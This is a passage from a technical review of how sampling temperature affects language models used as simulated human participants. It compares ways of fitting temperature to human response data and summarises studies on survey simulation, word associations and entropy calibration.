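A later benchmark from some of the same researchers shows what happens without a fitted scale. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, ran each model at least ten times on every item and compared its answers with those of children aged 5 to 12. To avoid infinite divergences, they added $10^{-12}$ to the share of each option. Suppose that 10% of children choose a picture that the model never chose in its ten runs. That picture alone then adds

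$$0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-12}} = 2.5 \text{ nats}$$

to the divergence, more than guessing among four pictures could ever score. A large divergence may therefore mean that a model makes different errors from children, or simply that it gives the same answer every time. Fitting a temperature to logits helps to separate these explanations.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) also fitted temperatures for language models by minimising divergence, using exam questions.

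### Matching a statistic

The other family of targets sets the temperature so that the model matches people on a measure of how much they vary, such as the mean entropy, the rate at which two people agree, or the mean probability of the top choice.

Raising the temperature, as already shown, raises the entropy and lowers the probability of the top choice. It also lowers agreement, which follows from a general result that Mattei and Loureiro describe. For any convex function $\varphi$, the sum

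$$\sum_k \varphi(p_k)$$

never rises as the temperature rises. With $\varphi(p) = p^2$, the sum is the agreement rate. Each of the three statistics therefore matches at no more than one temperature, provided the model's logits are not all tied.

This guarantee covers the spread of answers to each item, but not the overall share of answers that each option receives. Suppose a model favours "yes" by a gap of 4 on one question and "no" by a gap of 1 on another. At a temperature near zero, half of its answers are "yes". At a temperature of 1, "yes" gets 98% of the answers to the first question and 27% to the second, or 63% overall, so raising the temperature makes the overall split less even. Mattei and Loureiro warn about this effect, which matters to anyone who tunes a temperature to match the overall share of "yes" answers in a survey.

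With rating scales, researchers can match the mean and the standard deviation, as Milano and Marocco (2026) did in *Beyond Persona Prompting* for simulated answers to personality questionnaires. A single temperature generally can't match both exactly, so the search has to settle for a compromise. Even when both match, the distributions can have different shapes. If answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the mean is 3, the variance is 2 and the entropy is 1.61 nats. If a quarter of people choose 1, half choose 3 and a quarter choose 5, the mean and variance are the same, but the entropy is only 1.04 nats.

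Matching a statistic also carries over any bias in the human estimate. In the running example, groups of ten people give an average entropy estimate of 0.267 nats instead of 0.325. Matching the lower figure would give the top choice a probability of 0.925 instead of 0.90, at a temperature of 0.40 instead of 0.46. Fitting by NLL avoids this problem because having few answers per item makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it.

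### The closest distribution with a given entropy

A researcher can give a model's probabilities a chosen entropy in many ways, such as mixing them with a uniform distribution or moving some probability from the top choice to the second. A theorem singles out changing the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro present the theorem for classifiers and trace a version of it back to at least 1978.

Let $p$ be the model's original probabilities for one item, with a single top choice and no zeros, and let $h$ be the entropy we want. Adjusting the temperature until the entropy equals $h$ gives the distribution $q$ with the smallest divergence $D(q \,\|\, p)$ of all distributions with entropy $h$.

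One proof needs only the fact that a divergence is never negative. Write $p_\beta$ for the model's distribution at the right inverse temperature, so that $\ln p_\beta(k) = \beta \ln p(k) - \ln Z$ for some constant $Z$. For any $q$ with the same entropy,

$$0 \le D(q \,\|\, p_\beta) = -h - \beta \sum_k q_k \ln p(k) + \ln Z$$

If $q$ is $p_\beta$ itself, the right-hand side is exactly zero. The average of $\ln p(k)$ must therefore be at least as high under $p_\beta$ as under any other $q$ with entropy $h$. Since

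$$D(q \,\|\, p) = -h - \sum_k q_k \ln p(k)$$

the highest average gives the smallest divergence.

Mattei and Loureiro illustrate the theorem with a model that gives three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.36 nats. To reach 0.90 nats with the least change, the temperature has to rise to about 2.7, which makes the probabilities 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the result depends on this measure of distance, and that under other measures changing the temperature is generally not the best way to reach the target entropy.

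The theorem concerns one item, but researchers normally use one temperature for all items. Summing the inequality above over the items partly justifies this, by showing that a single temperature achieves a given average entropy with the smallest total change to the model's probabilities.

A single temperature is not enough if every item has its own target. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) proves this for the reverse problem of finding the probabilities with the highest entropy while keeping the average logit above a certain level. The solution has one temperature if that requirement applies only to the total over all images, one for each image if it applies to each image separately, and one for each location in each image if it applies to each location.

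When people are nearly unanimous on some items and divided on others, matching the average entropy can therefore give the wrong entropy on every item. In the example where half the items split 95 to 5 and half split 65 to 35, human entropy is 0.199 nats on the first half and 0.647 on the second. A model with the same gap between options on every item, matched to the average, would have an entropy of 0.423 on both. Matching each item would take temperatures of 0.34 and 1.62, but a researcher can find these only by first asking people about every item, which leaves little for the model to predict.

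The theorem also doesn't guarantee closeness to people, because the distribution it identifies is the one closest to the original model, mistakes included. In the running example, setting the temperature to 0.46 is the smallest change that matches human entropy, but it moves the model further from people, with a misfit of 0.352 nats instead of 0.248.

### Three statistics, three temperatures

In the running example, people split 90 to 10 on every item and the model's confidence never varies, so entropy, agreement and the mean top-choice probability all give 0.90. They stop agreeing once items differ in how much they divide people. With the 95 to 5 and 65 to 35 splits, and a model that favours the popular option by a gap of 1 every time, the results are as follows:

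| Target | Top-choice probability | Temperature | Two answers agree | Mean entropy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean top-choice probability | 0.80 | 0.72 | 68.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.835 | 0.62 | 72.5% | 0.447 | 0.505 |
| Mean entropy | 0.850 | 0.58 | 74.5% | 0.423 | 0.509 |
| (People) | 0.80 | | 72.5% | 0.423 | |

No row matches people on all three statistics. Agreement and entropy are curved functions of the top-choice probability, so their averages over a mixture of easy and hard items differ from their values on an item of average difficulty. Items on which people are nearly unanimous raise their average agreement more than divided items lower it, and lower their average entropy more than divided items raise it. The model has no nearly unanimous items, so it has to be more confident on every item to match people's agreement or entropy.

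Minimising NLL also gives 0.80 here, because the model ranks the options correctly on every item and its accuracy therefore equals the noise ceiling.

The order of the temperatures depends on whether people or the model vary more from item to item. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every item, while the model gives the popular option a probability of 0.95 on half the items and 0.65 on the rest. Matching the mean top-choice probability leaves the temperature at 1, but matching agreement raises it to 1.29 and matching entropy raises it to 1.36.

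NLL differs only slightly between the rows of the table, so the choice of statistic matters little to a forecaster in this case. It matters more to a researcher who simulates participants and analyses how often they agree. That researcher should choose the temperature that matches agreement, because the one that matches entropy would make agreement two percentage points too high.

### The price of human variability

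In the running example, the model has human variability at a temperature of 0.46, where its top choice has a probability of 0.90. The cost of matching depends on how often the model ranks the wrong option first. For the three models of the same people, it is:

| Items where the model favours the popular option | Accuracy on individual answers | NLL at the likelihood-fitted temperature | NLL at 0.90 | Confidence minus accuracy at 0.90 |
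|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.573 | 0.677 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.680 | 1.028 | 0.32 |

The first model is unchanged, because its likelihood-fitted temperature already matches human variability. The second model's loss rises by about 0.10 nats per answer, and it becomes overconfident by 16 percentage points. The third now predicts much worse than a coin toss, which has a loss of 0.693. The researcher could not have detected this from the matching procedure, because entropy, agreement and top-choice probability do not depend on which option the model favours, so a model that ranked the options at random would get the same temperature.

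The second model also strongly favours the wrong option on a fifth of the items, where 90% of people choose one option and 90% of simulated participants choose the other. At the likelihood-fitted temperature, only 74% of simulated participants choose the wrong option on those items.

One objection to matching is that it hides the model's faults. Data simulated at 0.90 look like good human data, with clear majorities and a believable amount of disagreement, but a reader cannot tell which majorities are wrong. Data simulated at 0.74 are noisier, and that noise reflects the limits of the model's ability to predict human choices. On this view, lowering the temperature removes a useful sign of those limits.

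One objection is that a model's faults should appear in the pattern of its choices rather than as noise. The extra noise at a temperature of 0.74 affects all items equally, including the four in five that the model gets right, so it does not help identify the items the model gets wrong. It does not correct those items either, because most simulated participants still choose the wrong option on them at any temperature.

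Comparing agreement rates supports this reply:

| Probability of the top choice | Two people agree | Two simulated participants agree | A person and a simulated participant agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 82% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 82% | 69.2% |

At 0.74, simulated participants agree with real people exactly as often as with each other. Someone who looked only at the last two columns would conclude that they were ordinary members of a very noisy population. At 0.90, they are as consistent as people but agree with people much less often than people agree among themselves. Noise can't explain that difference, so it has to come from the model's preferences. (The rate in the last column would be no use as a target itself. It keeps rising as the temperature falls, and reaches 74% when the model always gives its top choice.)

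I find the reply convincing when researchers have human answers to compare with, as in tests of a model. It is weaker when the simulated data concern questions that nobody has asked people yet, because the wrong majorities would go unnoticed. Anyone using a matched temperature should at least report how often the model's top choice agrees with people on similar items.

Matching human variability can make other aspects of a model's responses worse, even when those responses vary too little and the temperature has to rise. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), higher temperatures made language models' word associations more varied but less typical. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), higher temperatures moved the correlations between simulated questionnaires further from the human ones.

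### Targets outside choice data

A temperature can also help predict reading times rather than choices. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, and psychologists measure this difficulty by surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the word in its context. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, asked whether surprisal would predict reading times better at a different temperature.

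They used four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and three collections of English texts for which other researchers had recorded reading times. For each temperature between 1 and 10, they calculated the surprisal of every word and added it to a regression that already included features such as word length and frequency. The best temperature was usually around 2.5 and never above 3.25. Compared with a temperature of 1, it increased surprisal's contribution to the fit by 14% to 89%.

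The same change made the models' calibration much worse, so a temperature that works well for predicting reading times can work badly for predicting words. For the smallest GPT-2, the expected calibration error in predicting the next token rose from 1.4% to 28.7% on one collection and from 2.5% to 35.9% on another.

Liu and colleagues found that much of the gain from a higher temperature may come from how GPT-2 tokenises words, rather than from human expectations being flatter than the model's. GPT-2 splits rare or long words into several tokens, and a word's surprisal is the sum over its tokens. Raising the temperature increased this sum for more than 90% of such words, and most of the improvement came from them. The higher temperature may therefore work mainly by increasing the predicted reading time for words that the model happens to split. To test this, they suggest retraining GPT-2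 with a vocabulary that contains every word in the texts as a single token.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, chose a temperature by testing how well it recovered known answers. They used choices in 50 medical dilemmas to infer how much weight doctors and language models give to four values, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. A regression on the choices produces a weight for each value, and a softmax turns the four weights into shares that sum to one. To set the softmax temperature, they created 500 artificial decision-makers with known shares and kept the temperature at which the recovered shares came closest to the true ones. This temperature determines how uneven the inferred priorities look, but does not affect how random anyone's choices are. The method also depends on the assumption that real decision-makers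 resemble the artificial ones.

### Choosing a target for a purpose

For forecasting, a proper score is the right target. NLL is the usual choice, and the Brier score is a reasonable alternative if a few confident misses should not dominate the result. Either can work with one answer per item. Matching a statistic would make the forecasts worse whenever the model has ranking errors, and would also need several answers per item.

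A power analysis estimates how many participants a study needs, which depends on how much people vary. Suppose a researcher plans to test whether a majority prefers one of two options, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If people split 90 to 10, the standard approximate formula gives about 10 participants. If the researcher relies on simulated participants at the likelihood-fitted temperature, who split 74 to 26, the formula gives about 32, roughly three times as many as necessary.

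Pairwise agreement is a natural statistic to match because, with two options coded as 0 and 1, matching it also matches the average variance. The variance of the answers to an item is half the rate at which two people disagree on it.

For model recovery, matching a statistic gives every candidate model the same realistic amount of noise, as in the odd-one-out study. It makes sense to match the statistic that most affects the comparison and to check whether matching a different statistic changes the recovery rates.

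The best temperature for synthetic data depends on how they will be used. If the data will train another model to forecast human choices, the likelihood-fitted temperature is better. A model trained by log loss on answers drawn with probability 0.90 would learn to assign 90% probability to choices that match people's only 74% of the time. If the data will stand in for a human sample in a statistical analysis, the temperature should match human variability, because otherwise the standard errors will be wrong. If the analysis follows individuals across several questions, the simulated participants also need stable individual opinions, which a temperature can't provide.

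## Language models as simulated participants

Researchers also simulate participants with general-purpose language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, often at a temperature of 1 rather than a temperature fitted to human answers. At that setting, the models' answers usually vary less than people's, whereas fitting a temperature by likelihood makes answers vary more than people's.

### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

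To make a language model answer as a participant, a researcher writes a prompt with the instructions, materials and answer options that people saw, and asks for a reply in a fixed form, such as a single letter. In a task with many trials, the researcher adds each choice to the prompt for the next trial. The prompt can also include a persona, such as a description of the participant's age or personality. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *COGGYM*. They converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format, from which a program produces both a web page for people and a matching prompt for models.

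The most direct way to get a distribution of answers from a language model is to read the probabilities it assigns to the options. Before writing its answer, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher keeps only the logits for the option letters, such as A to D, and applies the softmax to them. Säuberli and colleagues did this with exam questions. The order of the options affects language models' answers, so they asked each question four times, with each option appearing once in each position, and averaged the probabilities. This method requires access to the logits, and the model must answer without reasoning first.

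A researcher can instead run the same prompt many times and treat each run as a participant. If the answer is a single token, this is a noisier way of measuring the same probabilities. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.95 has a 60% chance of choosing it ten times in ten runs, which would make the model look completely certain.

Researchers can also ask the model to state the distribution of responses, for example 30% for A and 70% for B. Wu and colleagues included the instruction "Do not answer as one participant" in their prompt for this. A stated distribution is a forecast of how people would answer, whereas option probabilities and repeated runs show how the model itself answers. The sampling temperature doesn't directly control the spread of the stated percentages.

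Wu and colleagues compared repeated runs with stated distributions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured the distance from people's answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

| Experiments | Stated distribution (median) | Ten runs (median) | All answers equally likely (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Images | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Video | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The repeated runs were about as far from people's answers as a distribution that ignores the question. This was mainly because the runs hardly differed from one another, although estimating a distribution from only ten runs also adds some distance. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also found in *SIMBENCH* that post-trained models' stated distributions were consistently closer to people's answers than their option probabilities were.

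The distribution a language model states can still be more spread out than people's actual choices. If the model is uncertain which option people favour, its forecast should reflect that by spreading probability across the options. When a researcher samples simulated participants from this forecast, the model's uncertainty appears as disagreement between participants.

### How little the answers vary

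Wu and colleagues also measured how much each model's answers to the same item varied over repeated runs at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. A model that varies less than people do can still partly predict their typical answers. Gemini's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers across text items, whereas one group of people would explain about 93% of the variation in another's.

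Word associations show the same problem with far more possible answers. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* compared the first words that about 100 people gave in response to each of 490 cue words with the answers of three language models, each run 100 times per cue. People gave an average of 38.4 different answers to a cue. The models gave:

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
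|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

When the cue was "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen produced that answer in every run at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature brought Mistral's number of different answers close to the human number, but many of the added words were ones few people give. On a measure of how common an answer is among people, human answers average 1.67. Mistral's average fell from 1.50 at a temperature of 1 to 0.63 at 2, while Qwen's fell only from 2.56 to 2.47.

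Temperature had even less effect in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026). Brousse and Radpour added "even" or "only" to sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake", and asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 (70B) to rate the person's ability from 1 to 5. People's ratings averaged 2.07 with "even" and 4.31 with "only". The model's ratings averaged 1.41 with "even", and all 2,400 of its ratings with "only" were 5. When Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences, the model's ratings barely changed.

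This can happen because of how the softmax converts logits into probabilities. If the top answer's logit is 10 above that of its only serious rival, the rival's probability is 0.005% at a temperature of 1 and only 0.7% at a temperature of 2. A 90 to 10 split would require a temperature of about 4.6.

Such high temperatures make irrelevant tokens too likely when the model can write any token. Suppose its vocabulary contains 100,000 irrelevant tokens, each with a logit 20 below the top one. Together they have a probability of 0.02% at a temperature of 1, but 82% at a temperature of 2. Applying the softmax only to the answer options avoids this. Some companies don't let users change the temperature. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had to run GPT-5 at a temperature of 1 in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* because its setting was fixed.

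Molinaro and colleagues studied a longer task, a game in which players repeatedly choose one of six potions to brew and try to discover its recipe. They compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five language models. People explored gradually and in different ways, while most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed surprisingly badly. Runs of the same model differed little, even though each run's later prompts depended on its earlier choices.

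### Why the error is the opposite of the earlier one

At the likelihood-fitted temperature, a model's mean entropy equals its log loss on people's answers, which is human entropy plus misfit. This equality need not hold for a general-purpose language model at a temperature of 1. Hu and colleagues explain that post-training lowers entropy because reinforcement learning rewards a model for concentrating on one highly rated answer, even if other answers are just as valid. They contrast this with a base model, which learns to predict text and spreads its probability widely because its loss rises steeply if it gives a low probability to something people wrote.

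We can make the running example resemble such a model by widening the gap between its logits from 1 to 5. People still split 90 to 10, and the model still favours the popular option on 80% of items:

| Temperature | Top-choice probability | Model entropy | NLL | Two simulated answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unadjusted) | 0.993 | 0.040 | 1.307 | 98.7% |
| 2.28 (variability-matched) | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.677 | 82% |
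| 4.78 (likelihood-fitted) | 0.74 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 61.5% |

The unadjusted model makes the same ranking errors as before, but with high confidence. As the temperature rises, its entropy first reaches the human level of 0.325 nats and only later equals its loss. This order holds for any imperfect model that starts out less random than people, because entropy rises steadily with temperature and the likelihood-fitted model has more entropy than people do. Fitting an overconfident language model's temperature by likelihood therefore makes it more variable than people.

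### Temperatures set from human data

Säuberli and colleagues fitted the temperatures of 18 post-trained models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to test-takers' answers. They used 549 questions from American school tests in reading, history and economics, and 504 reading questions for learners of English. For each model and each group of questions, they chose the temperature that minimised the average divergence from test-takers' response distributions to the model's probabilities. Because this is equivalent to fitting by likelihood, the fitted models were probably somewhat more random than the test-takers.

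Larger models needed higher temperatures because they put almost all their probability on one option. After this temperature correction, larger models also matched people's answers more closely. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a simple baseline built from the answer key. It gives the correct option the same probability on every question, fitted to people's answers, and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only on the easiest group of questions for English learners.

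The temperature corrected how often the models chose wrong answers, but not which ones. People tend to choose particular wrong options, and the models gave some of these almost no probability. The models' probabilities were also a poor guide to difficulty. In the easiest group, the correlation between a model's probability for the correct answer and the share of people who chose it was between 0.32 and 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, it was negative. These are best-case results, because Säuberli and colleagues fitted the temperatures to the same answers they used for evaluation.

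Milano and Marocco set the temperature by matching the average and the spread of questionnaire ratings. They started from two small language models, Qwen2.5 (1.5B) and Llama 3 (8B), and added components that take in a person's scores on five personality traits. They trained only these components, by maximising likelihood at a temperature of 1, on the answers of 15,775 people to 30 questionnaire items. To simulate a population, they drew trait scores from the human distribution and sampled each answer from the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5.

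They tried nine temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2 on both models and two questionnaires. They used one half of the human sample to choose the temperature and the other half to evaluate the result. In three of the four configurations the best temperature was 1.2, the highest they tried, and in the fourth it averaged 1.12. The match was still improving at 1.2, so the true optimum may be higher. Even at the best temperature, the error in the averages and spreads was between 0.39 and 0.54 points on the five-point scale.

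Two things could explain a best temperature above 1, even though training the components by likelihood should, if anything, make a model too random. First, the test items were not in the training loss, and a model can be overconfident on new items. Second, the target includes the average rating, and a higher temperature pulls every average towards the middle of the scale, which reduces the error if the model's averages are too extreme.

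### What stayed the same

Raising the temperature hardly changed the factor structure, meaning which items go together. Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together across people, and gives each item a loading that says how strongly it belongs to each group. Milano and Marocco compared human loadings $\lambda^H$ with simulated loadings $\lambda^S$ using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

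$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda^H_j \lambda^S_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^H_j)^2 \, \sum_j (\lambda^S_j)^2}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two patterns are identical, and comparing two halves of the human sample gives 0.988. On items left out of the training loss, the simulated populations averaged 0.85 with Qwen and 0.87 with Llama. Moving from a temperature of 1 to the best temperature changed the coefficient by at most 0.016.

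Milano and Marocco explain that a change of temperature acts roughly like stretching the spread of an item's ratings, which does not change the item's correlations with other items. Another possible reason is that if extra randomness weakens every simulated loading by the same factor, that factor cancels in the formula. The coefficient therefore shows that the pattern of loadings persisted, but not that the correlations stayed equally strong. Milano and Marocco also tested whether simulated personality predicted qualities such as grit and self-esteem, but only at a temperature of 1.

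### Noise is not a difference between people

Brousse and Radpour point out that running one model many times is not the same as asking many people. The runs vary because of noise around a single judgment, whereas people also differ in how they interpret a sentence.

A model can match the distribution of human answers to each question without matching how those answers are related. Suppose half of all people enjoy parties and like talking to strangers, while the other half do neither. A model that answers "yes" to each question with probability 0.5 matches both response distributions exactly. But if each answer is an independent draw, a quarter of its simulated participants enjoy parties and dislike talking to strangers, and another quarter do the reverse, although no real person in the example does either. The correlation between the two answers is 1 for people and 0 for the model, at any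 temperature.

Simulated people therefore need something that stays the same from one question to the next. Milano and Marocco compared several ways to provide it, using Qwen and measuring congruence with the human factor structure:

| What distinguishes simulated people | Items left out of the training loss | A different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| A personality profile written into the prompt | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
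| Trait scores fed to trained components | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.80 |

With trained components, the temperature only needs to supply the noise that remains once a person's traits are known. When the same 500 simulated people answered a questionnaire twice, their two sets of trait scores had an average correlation of between 0.63 and 0.69, so they were recognisably the same people but not perfectly consistent.

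Personas described in words also work less well in other studies. Hu and colleagues asked five models to predict the answers of particular groups instead of the general population, and all five did worse. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice. The questions were unusually hard because they were chosen as the ones on which groups differed most. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues told two models that they were university students in an experiment, like the real participants, but this made the models' behaviour only slightly more human.

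### Temperature for each token and for the whole answer

When an answer is longer than one token, applying the temperature at each token is not the same as applying it to the answer as a whole. The two-token model that Mattei and Loureiro constructed shows the difference. Each token is 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is again 1 with probability 0.51, nearly a coin flip. After a 0, it is 1 with probability only 0.01. The entropy of the complete answer changes with the temperature as follows:

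| Temperature at each token | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the first token | Average entropy of the second token | Entropy of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.693 | 0.501 | 1.194 |

Raising the temperature within the range 0.1 to 0.5 makes the whole answer less random, because the model is less likely to start with 1. The effect is small here, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language models.

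A larger problem is that a low temperature can make the model favour an answer that was not originally the most likely. In this example, the most likely complete answer is 00, with a probability of $0.49 \times 0.99 = 0.485$. But at a temperature near zero, the model picks the more likely token at each step and always answers 11, which originally had a probability of only 0.26.

Applying the temperature to whole answers avoids both problems. The researcher raises the probability of each complete answer to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, this gives 00 a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.48 when the temperature acts on each token. The calculation is easy for a survey with five fixed options of a few words each, if the model's probabilities are available, but free text has far too many possible answers.

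### Entropy calibration of generated text

With longer answers, a model's randomness may also fail to match its loss. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy-calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. For a single choice, fitting a temperature by likelihood guarantees this equality. Applying a temperature to whole texts would guarantee it too, but is computationally infeasible.

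Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models received the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a computer program and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Their per-token loss on the human-written continuation stayed roughly constant or fell slightly as the text got longer. The entropy of the text they generated was higher than this loss, and the gap grew with length.

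The likely cause is that small errors accumulate. A model learns to predict the next token of human text, but when it generates text it continues from its own tokens. Once it has produced something odd, the text is unlike what it was trained on, and its predictions become less certain. Larger models were barely better on the Wikipedia passages and stories. By one of Cao and colleagues' estimates, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

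Lowering the temperature at each token reduces the entropy but raises the log loss. Instruction tuning has the same two effects. It left the largest models with too little entropy, though not in every model family. Cao and colleagues proved that a model can in principle be calibrated without raising its log loss. Their procedure makes a token less likely if the text that would follow it has high entropy. It assumes that another model can predict that entropy accurately, and it is too slow to use in practice.

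A language model is entropy-calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on human text. Even such a model would write more randomly than people do, because its loss is the entropy of human writing plus a term for how poorly the model fits that writing. Base models are more random still, because the entropy of their text exceeds their loss. This extra randomness matters for simulated participants who write long answers, but not for those who only choose a letter.

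### Agreement, disagreement and post-training

The benchmark of Hu and colleagues, SimBench, gives a broader view of how well language models predict the distribution of people's answers. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ChaosNLI. For a human response distribution $P$, a model's distribution $Q$ and the uniform distribution $U$, the score is

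$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|}{\sum_k |P_k - U_k|}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and nine scored below 0. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. Larger models generally did better, but reasoning before answering did not help. A reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens changed Claude's score from 40.5 to 39.5.

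Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more varied, and post-training made the models worse on the most divided questions. This fits the explanation that post-training concentrates probability on a single answer. In a statistical breakdown, the direct effect of post-training, probably better instruction-following, raised the score by 6.5 points, while lower entropy reduced it by 1.7 points.

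The size of this trade-off is uncertain because of two features of the test. Hu and colleagues read option probabilities from base models but asked post-trained models to state a distribution, so the two groups differ in method as well as model. The score is also very sensitive to prediction errors when people are almost evenly divided. For example, a model that predicts a 60 to 40 split when people split 52 to 48 scores −300.

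### Centaur

Unlike models trained to be helpful, Centaur is the base version of Llama 3.1 (70B) with a small number of added parameters trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Because this training minimised log loss, it also adjusted the scale of the logits. On experiments like those in the training data, Centaur's entropy at a temperature of 1 should therefore be close to its loss, and its simulated participants should be at least as random as people.

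As with CORE, that entropy mixes human variability with misfit, and the mixture changes during a session. Each training prompt contained one participant's whole session, so the model predicts each choice from that person's earlier choices. On the first trial, its uncertainty includes all the differences between people. Later, its predictions can reflect some of the participant's habits, and more of the remaining uncertainty comes from that person's inconsistency or from misfit.

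When Centaur simulates a participant, the earlier choices in the prompt are its own instead of a person's. Its entropy and loss may then no longer match, for the same reason that they don't match in generated text. Choosing from a few options allows fewer strange continuations than free text does, but Molinaro and colleagues still often had to run the same prompt several times at a temperature of 1 before Centaur gave a valid answer.

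Although Centaur was trained on human choices, the ordinary post-trained version of Llama has simulated people better on new tasks. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, better than base Llama but worse than post-trained Llama, which scored 16.6. Hu and colleagues found that post-training helped mainly on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement. On the text experiments of Wu and colleagues, Centaur's average answers explained 42% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 48% for post-trained Llama.

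Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS*, object that predicting people's choices does not show that a model chooses the way people do. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so it would be expected to match them well whatever its mechanism. They also report that language models without this training could predict choices in a two-step decision task about as well when given information about the task's structure. Some of the remaining differences from Centaur were not statistically significant.

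This criticism is about the model's mechanism, not its variability, so it matters less to a researcher who only needs simulated choices with realistic statistics. But it limits what psychologists can infer from Centaur's entropy. Without evidence that the model decides as people do, its randomness can't be used to estimate the noise in human decisions.
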